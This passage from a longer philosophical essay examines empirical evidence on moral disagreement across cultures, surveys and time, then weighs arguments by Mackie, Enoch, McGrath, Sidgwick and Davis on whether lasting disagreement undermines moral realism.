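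The psychologist Dylan Smith and colleagues (2006) came closest to finding Mill's competent judges. They studied people with a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen into a bag. Some patients later have the operation reversed, so they have lived both with a colostomy and without one. The researchers asked people how much of a ten-year life they would give up to live without a colostomy. Current patients would give up a little over a year and a half on average. Former patients would give up about three and a half years, almost exactly the same as members of the public who had never had a colostomy.

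If Mill was right, the former patients should settle the matter, and a colostomy is about as bad as the public thinks. They may remember correctly, and the current patients may be making the best of something they would be very glad to lose. But the former patients may instead have forgotten how well they coped, and the current patients may have adapted to a life that is better than outsiders suppose. Nina's adviser would face the same uncertainty when her memories returned, because she would be judging a life she no longer lived.

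## What the record of moral disagreement shows

If people who reason well tend to agree about what is good, anthropologists, psychologists and pollsters should have found some sign of it. They have collected a great deal of evidence about what people value, but few were looking for fundamental disagreement, the kind that facts and better reasoning would not resolve. Researchers can only question people as they are and try to work out whether ignorance or bad reasoning explains the differences.

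### Cruelty to animals among the Hopi

Richard Brandt studied the ethics of the Hopi, a Native American people in Arizona, long before he proposed his test for rational desires. He learned that Hopi children caught birds, tied strings to them and played with them so roughly that the birds often died. Hopi adults did not object, though most white Americans would have called the game cruel.

Brandt looked for a belief that could explain the difference. The Hopi might have thought, for example, that birds feel very little, or that an animal that suffers gets a reward after death. He found no such belief. If anything, the Hopi seemed to regard animals as closer to humans than white Americans did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded in 1954 that non-moral beliefs could not explain the difference, and that the two groups had different basic moral attitudes.

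If he was right, the disagreement is close to a disagreement about the ultimate good, because a hedonist thinks that a bird's pain is bad in itself. But the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams has criticised his study, and an outsider can't easily be sure that two groups understand an act in the same way. It is also unclear whether either group had thought much about the matter. Many white Americans who disliked the game also fished with hooks, and a Hopi father might have reconsidered if someone had asked him to compare the bird with his own dog.

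Later research has found that societies also differ in how much intentions affect their moral judgments. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) told stories about wrongdoing to 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small communities of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers. In one story, a man takes someone else's bag, either on purpose or because he thinks it is his own. Whether the wrongdoer acted on purpose mattered a great deal to people in Los Angeles and much less to people on the Fijian island of Yasawa. However, many Pacific islanders think that nobody can know what is in another person's mind, so part of this disagreement may be factual. People can also disagree about how much to blame the man and still agree that it is bad to lose one's bag.

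### Honour in the American South

White men in the American South are more likely than those in the North to kill someone over an argument. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett attributed this to a "culture of honour", which permits harsh responses even to minor insults. Many early settlers in the South came from herding regions, such as parts of Scotland. A thief can take a herdsman's whole livelihood in one night, so a herdsman is safer if people know he will retaliate.

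Cohen, Nisbett and their colleagues tested for this culture among male students at the University of Michigan. A man working for the researchers bumped into some of the students in a corridor and called them a rude name. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by 79% in the southerners he insulted and 33% in the northerners. Among students who walked down the corridor without being insulted, it rose by 42% in southerners and 39% in northerners. The insult therefore had a large effect on southerners and apparently none on northerners.

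In another experiment, Cohen and Nisbett sent employers around the country letters from an invented job applicant with a criminal record. In some letters, he had killed a man who boasted of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to a fight. In others, he had stolen cars. Employers in the South and West answered the killer more warmly and helpfully than northern employers did, but the regions did not differ in how they treated the car thief. One southern shop owner told the killer that anyone could have ended up in his situation.

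John Doris and Alexandra Plakias tentatively argued in 2008 that this disagreement would probably survive under ideal conditions. Northerners and southerners can agree about what the man in the bar said and what happened next. Neither group is obviously more ignorant or biased, so it is hard to say what mistake either would have to correct.

One reply is that the two groups have the same values but live in different circumstances. If everyone in a town expects men to retaliate, a man who ignores an insult may really be in danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar reply about polygamy, which some societies accept and others condemn. Each society's judgment may apply only to its own conditions, and both judgments could follow from a more basic principle that everyone accepts. This reply works well for Scottish herdsmen, who had cattle to protect, but less well for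 students in Michigan, who had none.

The philosopher David Brink replies differently. He thinks most people have never tried to make their moral beliefs systematic, and that this is a shortcoming, like ignorance. If so, Cohen and Nisbett's evidence falls well short of showing that the disagreement is fundamental. A student whose cortisol rose in the corridor may have thought his own anger foolish five minutes later. The employers' letters come closer to considered judgments, but nobody argued with the employers to see if they would change their minds.

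The experiments also don't show what people in a culture of honour think is good for its own sake, because neither distinguishes between two possible reasons for wanting to answer an insult. A man might want to answer one because he fears what will happen if others think he is weak, in which case his reputation is an instrumental good. If he would still want to answer it knowing that nobody would ever hear about it, he may value honour as an end.

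### Seven behaviours in sixty societies

The anthropologists Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for moral agreement in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*. They think morality is a collection of solutions to the problems of working together, and they predicted that every society would approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour.

Curry and his colleagues tested this on written descriptions of 60 societies from six regions of the world. For each society, the archive had at least 1,200 pages of material, and an anthropologist who knew the language had lived there for more than a year. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and recorded whether each one described any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A reader who did not know what the researchers hoped to find checked the relevant paragraphs, and the readers discussed their differences until they agreed.

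| Behaviour | Times described as good | Times described as bad | Share of societies where it was described as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 | 1 | 90% |
| Helping family | 214 | 0 | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 73% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 0 | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 0 | 58% |
| Being brave | 101 | 0 | 53% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 0 | 15% |

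The behaviour was considered good in 961 of 962 cases. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk described respect for property as good. The figure for dividing resources was low because the researchers used a strict definition and anthropologists often did not write about the subject, so it does not show that most societies reject fairness.

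The result is impressive, but the method made disapproval hard to find. If an anthropologist merely mentioned "family loyalty" or "property rights", the readers counted this as approval. They counted a society as respecting property even if its members only refrained from robbing their own group, so one that praised cattle raids on its neighbours could still qualify. They also counted revenge as a form of reciprocity, so a society that demands a death for every killing and one that demands an apology and compensation would both appear to value reciprocity.

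Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the study to another 196 societies by using a computer to count words related to each of the seven values. They and five colleagues wrote the initial word lists. They then expanded the lists with a database of related words and removed irrelevant suggestions, such as anatomical synonyms for "member". They again found most of the seven values in most societies and in every region, with minor differences between regions and between societies that make a living in different ways.

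The larger sample makes it less likely that the first 60 societies were unusual. But a word count mainly detects whether a text discusses a subject, and anthropologists wrote the texts using their own vocabulary. The count shows little about why people valued something or what they would give up for it.

### Whether cooperation is an ultimate good

Suppose people in two villages both praise bravery in battle. People in one think that dying bravely pleases the ancestors, while people in the other only want to keep raiders away from their children. Both villages would count in favour of Curry and colleagues' theory, although they disagree about what bravery is for. According to the theory, everyone praises behaviours like bravery because they solve problems, which is what one would expect of instrumental goods.

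But some people value cooperation for its own sake. A woman who sits with her dying brother may not be trying to solve any problem. Yudkowsky argued that evolution turned the search for novelty from a useful tactic into a goal in itself, and it may have done the same with loyalty and love for one's family. If so, the 60 societies may share several ultimate goods. A hedonist would answer that the woman and her brother are simply happier together, and the anthropologists' descriptions could not settle that dispute.

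The philosopher David Wong, in a comment on the study, points out that morality also includes ideals of a worthwhile life. Confucians, for example, admire a ritual for the grace with which someone performs it, not only because it helps people get along. Curry and his colleagues reply that a fulfilling life would presumably involve achieving all of a person's goals, but that only the cooperative ones are moral. This keeps their theory tidy but leaves out much of what philosophers have disagreed about since Aristotle.

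Even people who share the same ultimate goods may rank them differently. Wong notes that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi thought a son should do what is right even against his father's wishes. Curry and his colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before group and others did the reverse, but they did not measure how strongly people held each value or how people resolved conflicts between them.

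*Moral Universalism*, a working paper based on surveys of 64,000 people in 60 countries, provides some evidence about these rankings. It examines how far people extend the same concern to strangers as to those close to them. The answers varied widely within and between countries, and almost all of the variation reflected different moral views about how to treat different relationships. So people who agree that they should help their families can still disagree about how much of that help a stranger deserves.

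Self-interest may explain some disagreements about how to weigh values. In another comment on Curry's study, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other for a shared payment. The player who had worked harder thought it fairer to divide the money according to work, while the other thought equal shares were fairer. Both valued fairness, but each preferred the version that paid them more. Better reasoning might remove such disagreements, but it is less likely to settle how Confucius and Xunzi should have weighed a father against a sheep's owner.

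### Disagreement among philosophers

Parfit, Brian Leiter and some other philosophers give special weight to disagreements within their own profession, whose members should be closer to ideal conditions than most people.

In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed academic philosophers, mostly in the English-speaking world, and about 1,800 replied. Asked which moral theory is right, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics (which focuses on good character), 32% deontology (which focuses on duties and includes Kant's view), and 31% consequentialism. If each philosopher had chosen exactly one theory in these proportions, two picked at random would disagree about two-thirds of the time.

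The philosophers Bourget and Chalmers surveyed also disagreed about what makes a life go well. Just over half favoured an "objective list" of goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that benefit people whether or not they want them. About a fifth thought people benefit from getting what they want, and fewer still favoured hedonism. When asked about Nozick's experience machine, 77% said they would not enter it and 13% said they would.

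The results changed only modestly from an earlier survey in 2009. Support for moral realism rose from 56% to 62%, while support for anti-realism fell from 28% to 26%. Support for all three moral theories rose, and virtue ethics doubled from 18%. But much of that increase may come from the format, since about a third of philosophers chose "other" in 2009 and the later survey made it easier to endorse more than one theory. The surveys were also only eleven years apart, a short time in a dispute that began before Aristotle.

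Philosophers agreed much more about some particular acts. In the 2020 survey, 82% thought that abortion in the first three months of pregnancy is permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75% thought that capital punishment is impermissible. This fits Parfit's hope that the rival theories would lead to the same verdicts. However, academic philosophers also tend to have similar educations and political views, which could explain the agreement. They were more divided about eating animals, where the answer depends partly on how much an animal's pleasure and pain matter.

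Years of training may also leave philosophers further from ideal conditions than they think. Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can turn it onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, he can stop it only by pushing a man in front of it. People tend to judge turning the trolley more harshly if they have just read about pushing the man, although the order has nothing to do with what is right.

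In a 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which moral cases were presented affected professional philosophers' judgments as much as other people's, and influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In 2015 they made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it, but this did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue, or that they already had a settled opinion about it, were no less affected.

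These experiments make it harder to treat disagreement between philosophers as fundamental, because the participants were still making an error that they would presumably want to correct. They also make agreement between philosophers less impressive. But an order effect is usually a small shift in one person's answer on one day, and it doesn't easily explain why someone remains a Kantian for forty years. It could matter more at the start of a career, when an undecided student might lean towards Kant because of the case her lecturer mentioned first, and then spend decades finding better reasons for the view.

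### Values since 1981

The World Values Survey is the largest record of how ordinary people's values have changed. Since 1981, its interviewers have asked new samples of adults many of the same questions every few years. By 2022, 76 countries had taken part at least twice, and their respondents' answers to 40 questions about values can be compared across all seven rounds.

On 27 of the 40 questions, the countries' average answers moved further apart. The standard deviation of those averages grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for whether children should learn obedience. In each country's first survey on the question, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

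Different countries took part in different rounds, which could have created a false trend. But 33 countries took part in the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s, and they were also further apart in the two later decades than in the first. There was no clear increase between the 2000s and the 2010s, so the divergence may have slowed. Countries in the same region have become more alike, even as the regions have moved apart.

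Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, found more agreement in much of the same data. They looked at which way opinion moved on 33 moral issues in 94 societies. When they repeatedly split the societies into two random groups, opinion tended to shift most on the same issues in both, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.95. Acceptance of homosexuality grew fastest. The ratio of people who accepted it to people who did not nearly doubled every ten years, which would take a country from 20% acceptance to about 32% in a decade.

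Countries' moral views can change in the same direction and still grow further apart if they change at different speeds. Between about 2000 and 2020, average acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. The gap could eventually close as Canada nears the top of the scale if Hong Kong is only changing more slowly, but it will not if acceptance in Hong Kong levels off at a different point. The surveys cover too short a period to tell which is true.

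Strimling and his colleagues attribute the shared direction to the arguments people use. They think nearly everyone responds to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity persuade mainly conservatives. Suppose a town has 2,000 liberals and 2,000 conservatives, and half of each group accept divorce. Each person hears one argument a year from a random neighbour. An argument for the opposite view persuades one listener in ten, but only one in twenty among liberals who accept divorce.

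In the first year, 50 liberals come to accept divorce and 25 stop accepting it, while 50 conservatives come to accept it and 50 stop. More liberals now accept divorce, so in the second year conservatives hear slightly more arguments for it than against it, and more of them come to accept it than stop. If this continues, nearly everyone in both groups eventually accepts divorce.

To test the theory, Strimling and colleagues asked 965 people in the United States and Greece which arguments could support each side of the 33 issues. Opinion around the world had tended to move towards the side with better arguments about harm, fairness and liberty (correlation 0.63). The theory failed on immigration, where support for equal rights fell although arguments about fairness favour it. Acceptance of parents beating their children also rose slightly in the countries with data.

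This gives some support to Michael Smith's claim that argument helps people agree, although the researchers compared trends and did not observe anyone changing their mind. It also suggests how people could come to agree without learning anything. In the imaginary town, nobody discovers a fact about divorce, but people eventually agree because one side's arguments appeal to more listeners.

More recent data fit the same trend. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) compares judgments about what is appropriate in daily life with similar judgments from 2000 to 2003. People in the 22 to 26 societies with data from both periods had generally become more permissive. The eighth round of the World Values Survey, scheduled for 2024 to 2026, should help show whether countries have continued to diverge.

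None of these questions is directly about the ultimate good. Someone may accept divorce because unhappy marriages cause suffering, because she values freedom, or because her church has changed its teaching. An Australian and a Pakistani who both want their children to live good lives might disagree only about whether obedience helps. Country averages also don't show disagreement within each country.

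### Whether the trend is moral progress

Michael Huemer argues that liberalism has spread because it is correct. He defines liberalism as respect for individuals, belief in their moral equality, and reluctance to use force. Over several centuries, many countries abolished slavery and judicial torture, gave women the vote, and gave up their colonies. Huemer thinks some people are better than others at seeing past the prejudices of their time, and that these people become reformers and gradually persuade everyone else.

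In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that prevailing views have improved on many issues, but they doubt that this is a good reason to expect future agreement. People today got their values from the same history they are judging, so it is unsurprising that they think it has moved in the right direction. People in a world with very different values would probably think the same about their own history.

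Moorhouse and MacAskill offer three other explanations for why values have converged. One is that liberalism spread in a single large wave, and different values could easily have spread instead. If the industrial revolution had happened in China, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be much more authoritarian. Nobody can rerun history to check this, and the similar shifts of opinion in many countries give little help, because a wave that began in a few powerful countries could also have produced them.

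Another possibility is that industrial and post-industrial economies favour liberal values, perhaps because societies that hold them become richer. In the World Values Survey, people in richer countries tend to put more weight on self-expression. But Canada and Hong Kong had similar incomes per person in both 2000 and 2020, and views on homosexuality in the two places still diverged. Wealth may encourage liberal values only in some places, or its effects may take longer to appear in some than in others. If the economic explanation is right, the trend could stop or reverse when the economy changes.

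Their remaining explanation is that countries have an incentive to conform, since shared values make trade easier and war less likely. This may be why most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre two hundred years ago. The explanation fits the survey data less well, because international trade grew enormously in the same decades that countries' answers moved apart. Governments may conform in public while their citizens continue to disagree.

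The amount of progress also depends on whose standards one uses. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible and counts every additional happy life as a gain. If American women had kept having at least four children each, as they did for most of the nineteenth century, the United States would now have more than a billion people. The total utilitarian may therefore think that smaller families have prevented an enormous amount of happiness, while other people would count them as one of the great improvements in women's lives. The total utilitarian may also object to the growth of prisons and to factory farms, which did not exist in 1900 and now kill more than 70 billion land animals a year.

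Past progress may also have depended on mistreated groups standing up for themselves, as enslaved people, workers and women did through protests, strikes and arguments. Animals and people who do not exist yet cannot do this. Even if Huemer is right that reformers discovered truths about human equality, the same process might fail to settle how much animals matter or whether it is good to create more happy people. These questions bear more directly on the ultimate good than most of the issues on which opinion has changed.

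### What nobody has tested

No study has fully informed people who disagree about the ultimate good and given them long enough to reflect to see whether they still disagree. The closest are deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing papers, questions experts and discusses an issue, often for a weekend. This can correct many factual errors, but a weekend would not be long enough for a hedonist and a Catholic to examine each other's views, and the organisers usually ask about policies such as taxes or energy rather than the ultimate good.

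In a better test, researchers would start with people like Maria and Thomas, who disagree about euthanasia, and keep asking them what they want for its own sake. The researchers would need to vary the order in which participants heard the arguments, because order affects even experts' judgments. They would also need several groups that could not influence one another. If all the groups reached the same answer, social pressure within a group would be a less likely explanation. If people who started with the same views ended up far apart, the test would show how much the outcome depends on accident.

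The experiment might need to last for decades, and it would still leave a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises about all such evidence. Philosophers disagree about which influences count as errors. Some think emotion distorts moral judgment, while others think people need it to notice what matters. If Thomas still opposed euthanasia after twenty years because the thought of a doctor killing a patient horrified him, some researchers would record a fundamental disagreement and others would say he had not finished reflecting.

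## What lasting disagreement implies about moral truth

Suppose researchers ran this experiment, and after several decades a hedonist and a Catholic still disagreed about the ultimate good, even though both knew all the relevant facts and nobody could find a bias or a mistake in reasoning on either side. Some people would conclude that neither is right, because there is no truth about what is good for its own sake. Others would say that one of them may be right, but neither can know it.

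The Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus argued that nothing is good or bad by nature, because people disagree about what is good and bad. As it stands, this is a poor argument, since people have also disagreed about the shape of the Earth, and it was round whatever they believed. Later philosophers have tried to explain why disagreement about morality should be stronger evidence that there is no objective truth to find.

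### Mackie's argument from relativity

The Australian philosopher John Mackie offered the best-known explanation in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He accepted that disagreement alone proves nothing, since scientists disagree too. But he thought scientists disagree because they have too little evidence for their theories, and that moral disagreement has a different source. Philosophers usually read his "argument from relativity" as an inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning a doctor uses when she infers measles from a rash:

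1. Moral codes vary between societies, between periods, and between groups within a society.
2. This could be because people perceive objective values, but most of them perceive these values badly.
3. Or it could be because people's moral codes reflect their ways of life.
4. Differences in ways of life explain the variation better.
5. So there are probably no objective values.

Mackie thought, for example, that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than living monogamously because they approve of it. Anyone who thinks they perceive a moral fact has to explain why some groups perceive it clearly and others don't, and why each group's perceptions happen to match its customs.

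The philosopher Folke Tersman points out in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in March 2026, that the last step does not follow. A woman may approve of monogamy only because she grew up with it, and monogamy may still be right. Mackie's explanation of moral codes does not require objective values, but it does not rule them out. But if ways of life also explained why people came to agree about slavery, and why they make moral judgments at all, realists would lose much of their evidence.

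The existence of moral truths does not by itself predict how many people will discover them, so the variation is direct evidence against realism only if we add a claim about how easily people can discover such truths. The British philosopher David Wiggins supplied one when he wrote that a true claim will command agreement in favourable circumstances. If he was right, lasting disagreement between a fully informed hedonist and a fully informed Catholic suggests that there is no truth for them to find.

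Few realists want to say that no one can know any moral truths, but Tersman notes that they can limit themselves to claiming that people can learn some of them. A realist could say that people can know that torturing children is wrong, and leave open whether anyone can know a very general moral theory. This is a reasonable defence of realism, but anyone who hopes to identify the ultimate good would concede a lot by adopting it, because hedonism and its rivals are very general theories.

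### Several arguments under one name

David Enoch, a moral realist, suggests in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* (2008) that disagreement seems so damaging to realism partly because people confuse several different arguments. He asks whether each argument would trouble someone who did not already doubt that there are objective moral truths.

One argument against moral truth appeals to tolerance. It seems arrogant to tell people in another culture that their deepest moral convictions are false, so perhaps there is no moral truth for them to be wrong about. Enoch replies that this confuses a reason not to say something with a reason to think it false. A guest may have good reason not to tell his host that the soup is too salty, even when it is.

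Another argument concludes that there is no objective truth about whether slavery is wrong, because the ancient Greeks accepted it. But the Greeks may have been mistaken. To rule this out, we would have to assume that no society is ever mistaken about morality, and only someone who had already rejected moral realism would accept that.

Some philosophers say that physicists who disagree about a theory usually agree about which experiment would settle it, while people in moral disputes have no such method. Enoch thinks this claim about moral disputes could mean several things. If it means that people have no idea how to proceed, it is false, because they draw analogies, look for inconsistencies and imagine being in someone else's position. If it means that none of these methods is justified, it needs an argument.

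It could also mean that no method is sure to convince everyone. Enoch agrees that moral disagreement goes "all the way down" in this sense, but he sees no reason why it must be possible to convince everyone of a truth. Finally, it could mean that people disagree about which method to use. This is just one more disagreement, and treating it as evidence against realism assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

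Another argument assumes that people ought to do only what they would be motivated to do under suitable conditions. On this view, if people's motives differ enough, nothing is required of everyone, and it would not be true that Gibbard's coherent Caligula ought to stop torturing people. Enoch thinks this consequence is clearly false and that realists have no reason to accept the assumption.

### Why people disagree

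Enoch takes the argument he associates with Mackie more seriously, but he thinks realists can explain moral disagreement too. Moral questions are complicated, people reason badly, and many find it hard to imagine another person's situation. He gives particular weight to self-interest. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that people in rich countries should give nearly all their money to famine relief. If they are right, most of us must either give up most of what we own or admit that we are behaving terribly, so it would not be surprising if self-interest kept us from seeing that they were right.

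Mathematicians usually have much less at stake in a theorem than people have in a moral question, which may be why they disagree less. Enoch adds that people's moral views tend to suit their interests. It would have been strange if the American South had condemned slavery while the North defended it. Self-interest could also explain Mackie's observation about customs, since people who condemned their own way of life would have to change it.

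Bias explains many present disagreements well, but it does not explain the one between the hedonist and the Catholic, which arises under ideal conditions that exclude bias. Even in ordinary conditions, a philosopher seldom gains much by believing that knowledge is good only for the pleasure it brings.

Enoch also argues that the best explanation of disagreement depends on what else we have reason to believe. Someone with strong independent grounds for realism can reasonably prefer an explanation that fits it. Enoch accepts that someone with no view may find that disagreement counts a little against realism.

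### Disagreement without an apparent mistake

Suppose two intelligent and careful people, Joan and John, do the same long calculation and get different answers, though both are rested, sober and fully informed. We assume that one of them made a mistake, even before we find it, because we already believe that arithmetic has right answers.

Enoch thinks a realist can respond in the same way to moral disagreement. If there is a truth about the ultimate good, the disagreement between the hedonist and the Catholic is evidence that at least one of them has made a mistake. Anyone who insists that neither has made a mistake is assuming that there is no such truth, which begs the question against realism.

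This shows that a realist can consistently accept lasting disagreement, but it is less helpful for identifying the mistake. Joan and John can usually find the error by checking each other's work, whereas the hedonist and the Catholic still disagree after decades of checking. Enoch concedes that realists owe some explanation of why people like the hedonist and the Catholic appear to be faultless.

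A realist might say that some moral questions have no definite answer, just as Nina's possible lives may have no definite ranking. Perhaps there is no fact about whether Leah's calm is better than Omar's rapture. Enoch notes that Leah and Omar would then both be mistaken, because each believes that one is definitely better, so we would have two errors to explain instead of one. Tersman adds that careful people would probably notice that the question was vague and stop holding confident views about it.

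Like Sinhababu's case for hedonism, the inference from lasting disagreement to the absence of truth may undermine itself, because philosophers disagree about the inference too. So if the inference is good, there may be no truth about whether it is good. Its defenders could avoid this problem by finding a relevant difference between ethics and the rest of philosophy, or by combining disagreement with other evidence, such as evolutionary explanations of moral belief. Tersman thinks such a combined argument might succeed where disagreement alone fails, though he finds problems with every argument he surveys.

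### Whether they mean the same thing by "good"

Two people who apply the word "good" very differently may not be contradicting each other. In 1952 the British philosopher Richard Hare imagined groups who all use "good" as praise but apply it to almost entirely different things. If a word refers to whatever its users mostly apply it to, the groups are talking about different properties and could each be speaking truly, even though they still seem to disagree.

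Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons later imagined a planet called Moral Twin Earth. They supposed that how humans use "right" depends on whether an act produces the most happiness, while how the planet's inhabitants use it depends on whether an act fulfils certain duties. The word guides choices in the same way on both planets. If we met these people, we would probably think we disagreed with them about what is right, not that we had mistranslated a word.

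Hare concluded that moral language mainly expresses commands, which can conflict even if nobody has a false belief. Realists need a theory of meaning on which two groups that disagree about what is good are still talking about the same thing. Enoch replies that realists would have to explain what "good" refers to even if everyone agreed about morality. The problem is also less pressing for the hedonist and the Catholic, because they have argued for decades and agree about most ordinary uses of "good".

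### Whether anyone could know

There might be a truth about the ultimate good that nobody is in a position to know. Henry Sidgwick (1907) held in *The Methods of Ethics* that when two people's judgments conflict, at least one of them must be wrong. If one of them has no more reason to suspect the other of error than herself, comparing the judgments should leave her neutral, at least temporarily. Sidgwick was a hedonist, and his former student G. E. Moore rejected hedonism. If Sidgwick had regarded Moore as an equal, his principle would have required him to suspend judgment about hedonism.

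A simple calculation supports him. Suppose Ruth and Sam each answer yes-or-no moral questions correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, Ruth has a 50% chance of being right, because she is as likely to be right and Sam wrong as the reverse. If Ruth were instead right 90% of the time, Sam's disagreement should still reduce her confidence from 90% to about 69%.

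McGrath applied a similar principle to ethics in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008). On her principle, a belief is not knowledge if someone else denies it and the believer has no more reason to think that person mistaken than herself. McGrath argued that many beliefs about issues such as capital punishment and eating meat fail this test. She did not need to assume that the disagreements would survive ideal conditions, because two people can be equally well placed to judge even if both could be much better informed. Cosker-Rowland (2017) observes that disagreement is especially troubling when the other person is roughly our equal and seems just as well informed.

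One reply is that people rarely have good grounds for regarding an opponent as an equal on moral questions. We can compare two weather forecasters by checking their past forecasts, but we have no agreed list of moral answers to check people against. Maria may think Thomas is wrong about the related questions of euthanasia, suicide and the value of autonomy, which gives her a reason to trust him less. But Thomas can say the same about her, and neither can show that their record is better without relying on the beliefs in dispute.

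King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, argues that McGrath's main premise lacks adequate support and is probably false. In response, McGrath granted that people may sometimes have had good reason to think their opponents were more likely to be wrong, but maintained that people don't have such a reason in today's controversies. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, argues that supporters of marriage equality and gender equality do have such a reason now.

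Benjamin Lay had a real advantage over most of his neighbours in judging slavery because he had seen atrocities against slaves. Such advantages are easiest to identify when one person knows facts that the other has ignored. Under ideal conditions both people know the facts, so the hedonist and the Catholic would each need some other reason to think themselves better placed to judge the ultimate good.

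Other philosophers reject the principle itself. Some think that a person who has reasoned well from her evidence can keep her belief even when an equal disagrees. Others think that the same evidence can permit more than one conclusion. McGrath's principle also seems to undermine itself, because able philosophers dispute it. If McGrath has no more reason to suspect them of error than to suspect herself, then by the principle's own standard she does not know that it is true.

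Even if the principle is correct, it doesn't rule out all moral knowledge. Nearly everyone agrees that pain is bad, and McGrath treats someone who holds a very unusual view as less likely to be an equal. Tersman also cites research from 2025 suggesting that a clear majority of philosophers agree on several controversial issues in applied ethics. So the principle may allow people to know that pain is bad, but not that pain is the only thing bad for its own sake.

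The possibility that people could easily have believed something else is a broader threat to moral knowledge. If a nurse had accidentally switched two babies, the Catholic might have grown up among hedonists and defended their view just as ably. Some philosophers think a belief is knowledge only if the person could not easily have formed a false one by the same method. If so, disagreement could be a sign that all our moral methods are unreliable, even when they lead us to agree. But it is hard to say when two people are using the same method, or how easily something could have happened.

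### Truth without agreement and agreement without truth

Whether there are objective moral truths is a separate question from whether people would agree under ideal conditions. Parfit was a realist who expected agreement. Enoch is also a realist, but he thinks it highly implausible that careful reflection would remove all moral disagreement.

Realism cannot guarantee agreement because a truth may be hard to discover. There is a true answer to what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday, but historians could not reason their way to it if no evidence survives. Moral truths might be beyond us for other reasons, such as the limits of our intelligence or imagination. Enoch admits that moral truths nobody could discover would be little comfort to a realist. He thinks the most serious challenge to his view is explaining how people's moral beliefs could match objective truths. That challenge would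 remain even if everyone agreed, because their agreement might have nothing to do with those truths.

Anti-realists can expect agreement too. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts for reasons must value their own humanity, and that this commits them to valuing everyone else's. If she is right, all consistent agents share a basic moral commitment, but that commitment comes from what being an agent requires, not from an independent moral fact. Enoch considers this approach unconvincing and incompatible with realism.

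A shared human nature could also produce agreement, since natural selection can spread a moral belief whether or not it is true. Sharon Street argues that evolution explains much of our agreement about basic values better than objective truths do. If everyone on Earth became a hedonist, we would have to ask why before taking their agreement as evidence for hedonism. Enoch allows that agreement could have given realism some support, and that realism is slightly less plausible without it.

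The remaining combination is anti-realism without agreement. Many people assume it leads to relativism, the view that moral claims are true only relative to a framework, such as a culture's basic principles. The hedonist and the Catholic could then both be right, each relative to a different framework. But this seems to misdescribe their dispute, since each thinks the other is wrong. In *An Alternative to Relativism*, the philosopher John K. Davis argues that anti-realists can avoid relativism.

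### Davis's alternative to relativism

Davis defends a position he calls "divergentism", which holds that moral beliefs can be true or false, that their truth is not relative, and that people could still disagree under ideal conditions. He argues that it suits anti-realists who want to keep the idea of moral truth.

Davis reasons that if no independent facts make moral beliefs true, their truth must depend partly on the rules people follow when making moral claims. Some rules require consistency. Others concern whose judgments to trust, such as those of someone who is well informed, has had time to think and has nothing to gain. People also derive moral principles from their judgments and use those principles as further rules. Applying any of these rules takes judgment, so two people could follow them perfectly and reach different conclusions. We could prevent this only by writing the right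 answers into the rules, and people would disagree about those answers too.

However, Davis thinks the same rules require people to present their moral claims as simply true, so the hedonist and the Catholic cannot say that both are right or that the question has no answer. He compares this to a game whose rules forbid a tie but never settle who won. He suggests that people play it because they need to coordinate. For example, a country has to decide whether to execute anyone, and declaring that there is no truth about capital punishment would leave that undecided.

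Davis calls an error that remains under ideal conditions a "bare mistake". Judith Jarvis Thomson compared a woman who is pregnant despite using contraception to a householder whose locked window failed to keep out a burglar. The householder does not have to let the burglar stay. Two people might know every relevant fact and argument about abortion and still disagree about whether the comparison is good. Each would think the other had misjudged it, but could explain the mistake only by continuing to argue about abortion. By contrast, an optician can discover that a man has poor eyesight without knowing what he misread.

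Davis also uses bare mistakes to reply to Sidgwick. In ordinary life, when an equal disagrees with us, that is a sign that we may have forgotten a fact or made an error in logic. Under Davis's ideal conditions, everyone knows for certain that nobody has done so. The only remaining question is who has made a bare mistake, which is the same as asking who is right about abortion or the ultimate good. Each person can answer it with the reasons they already have. Davis thinks this helps explain why people give way more readily when they disagree about dividing a restaurant bill than about ethics.

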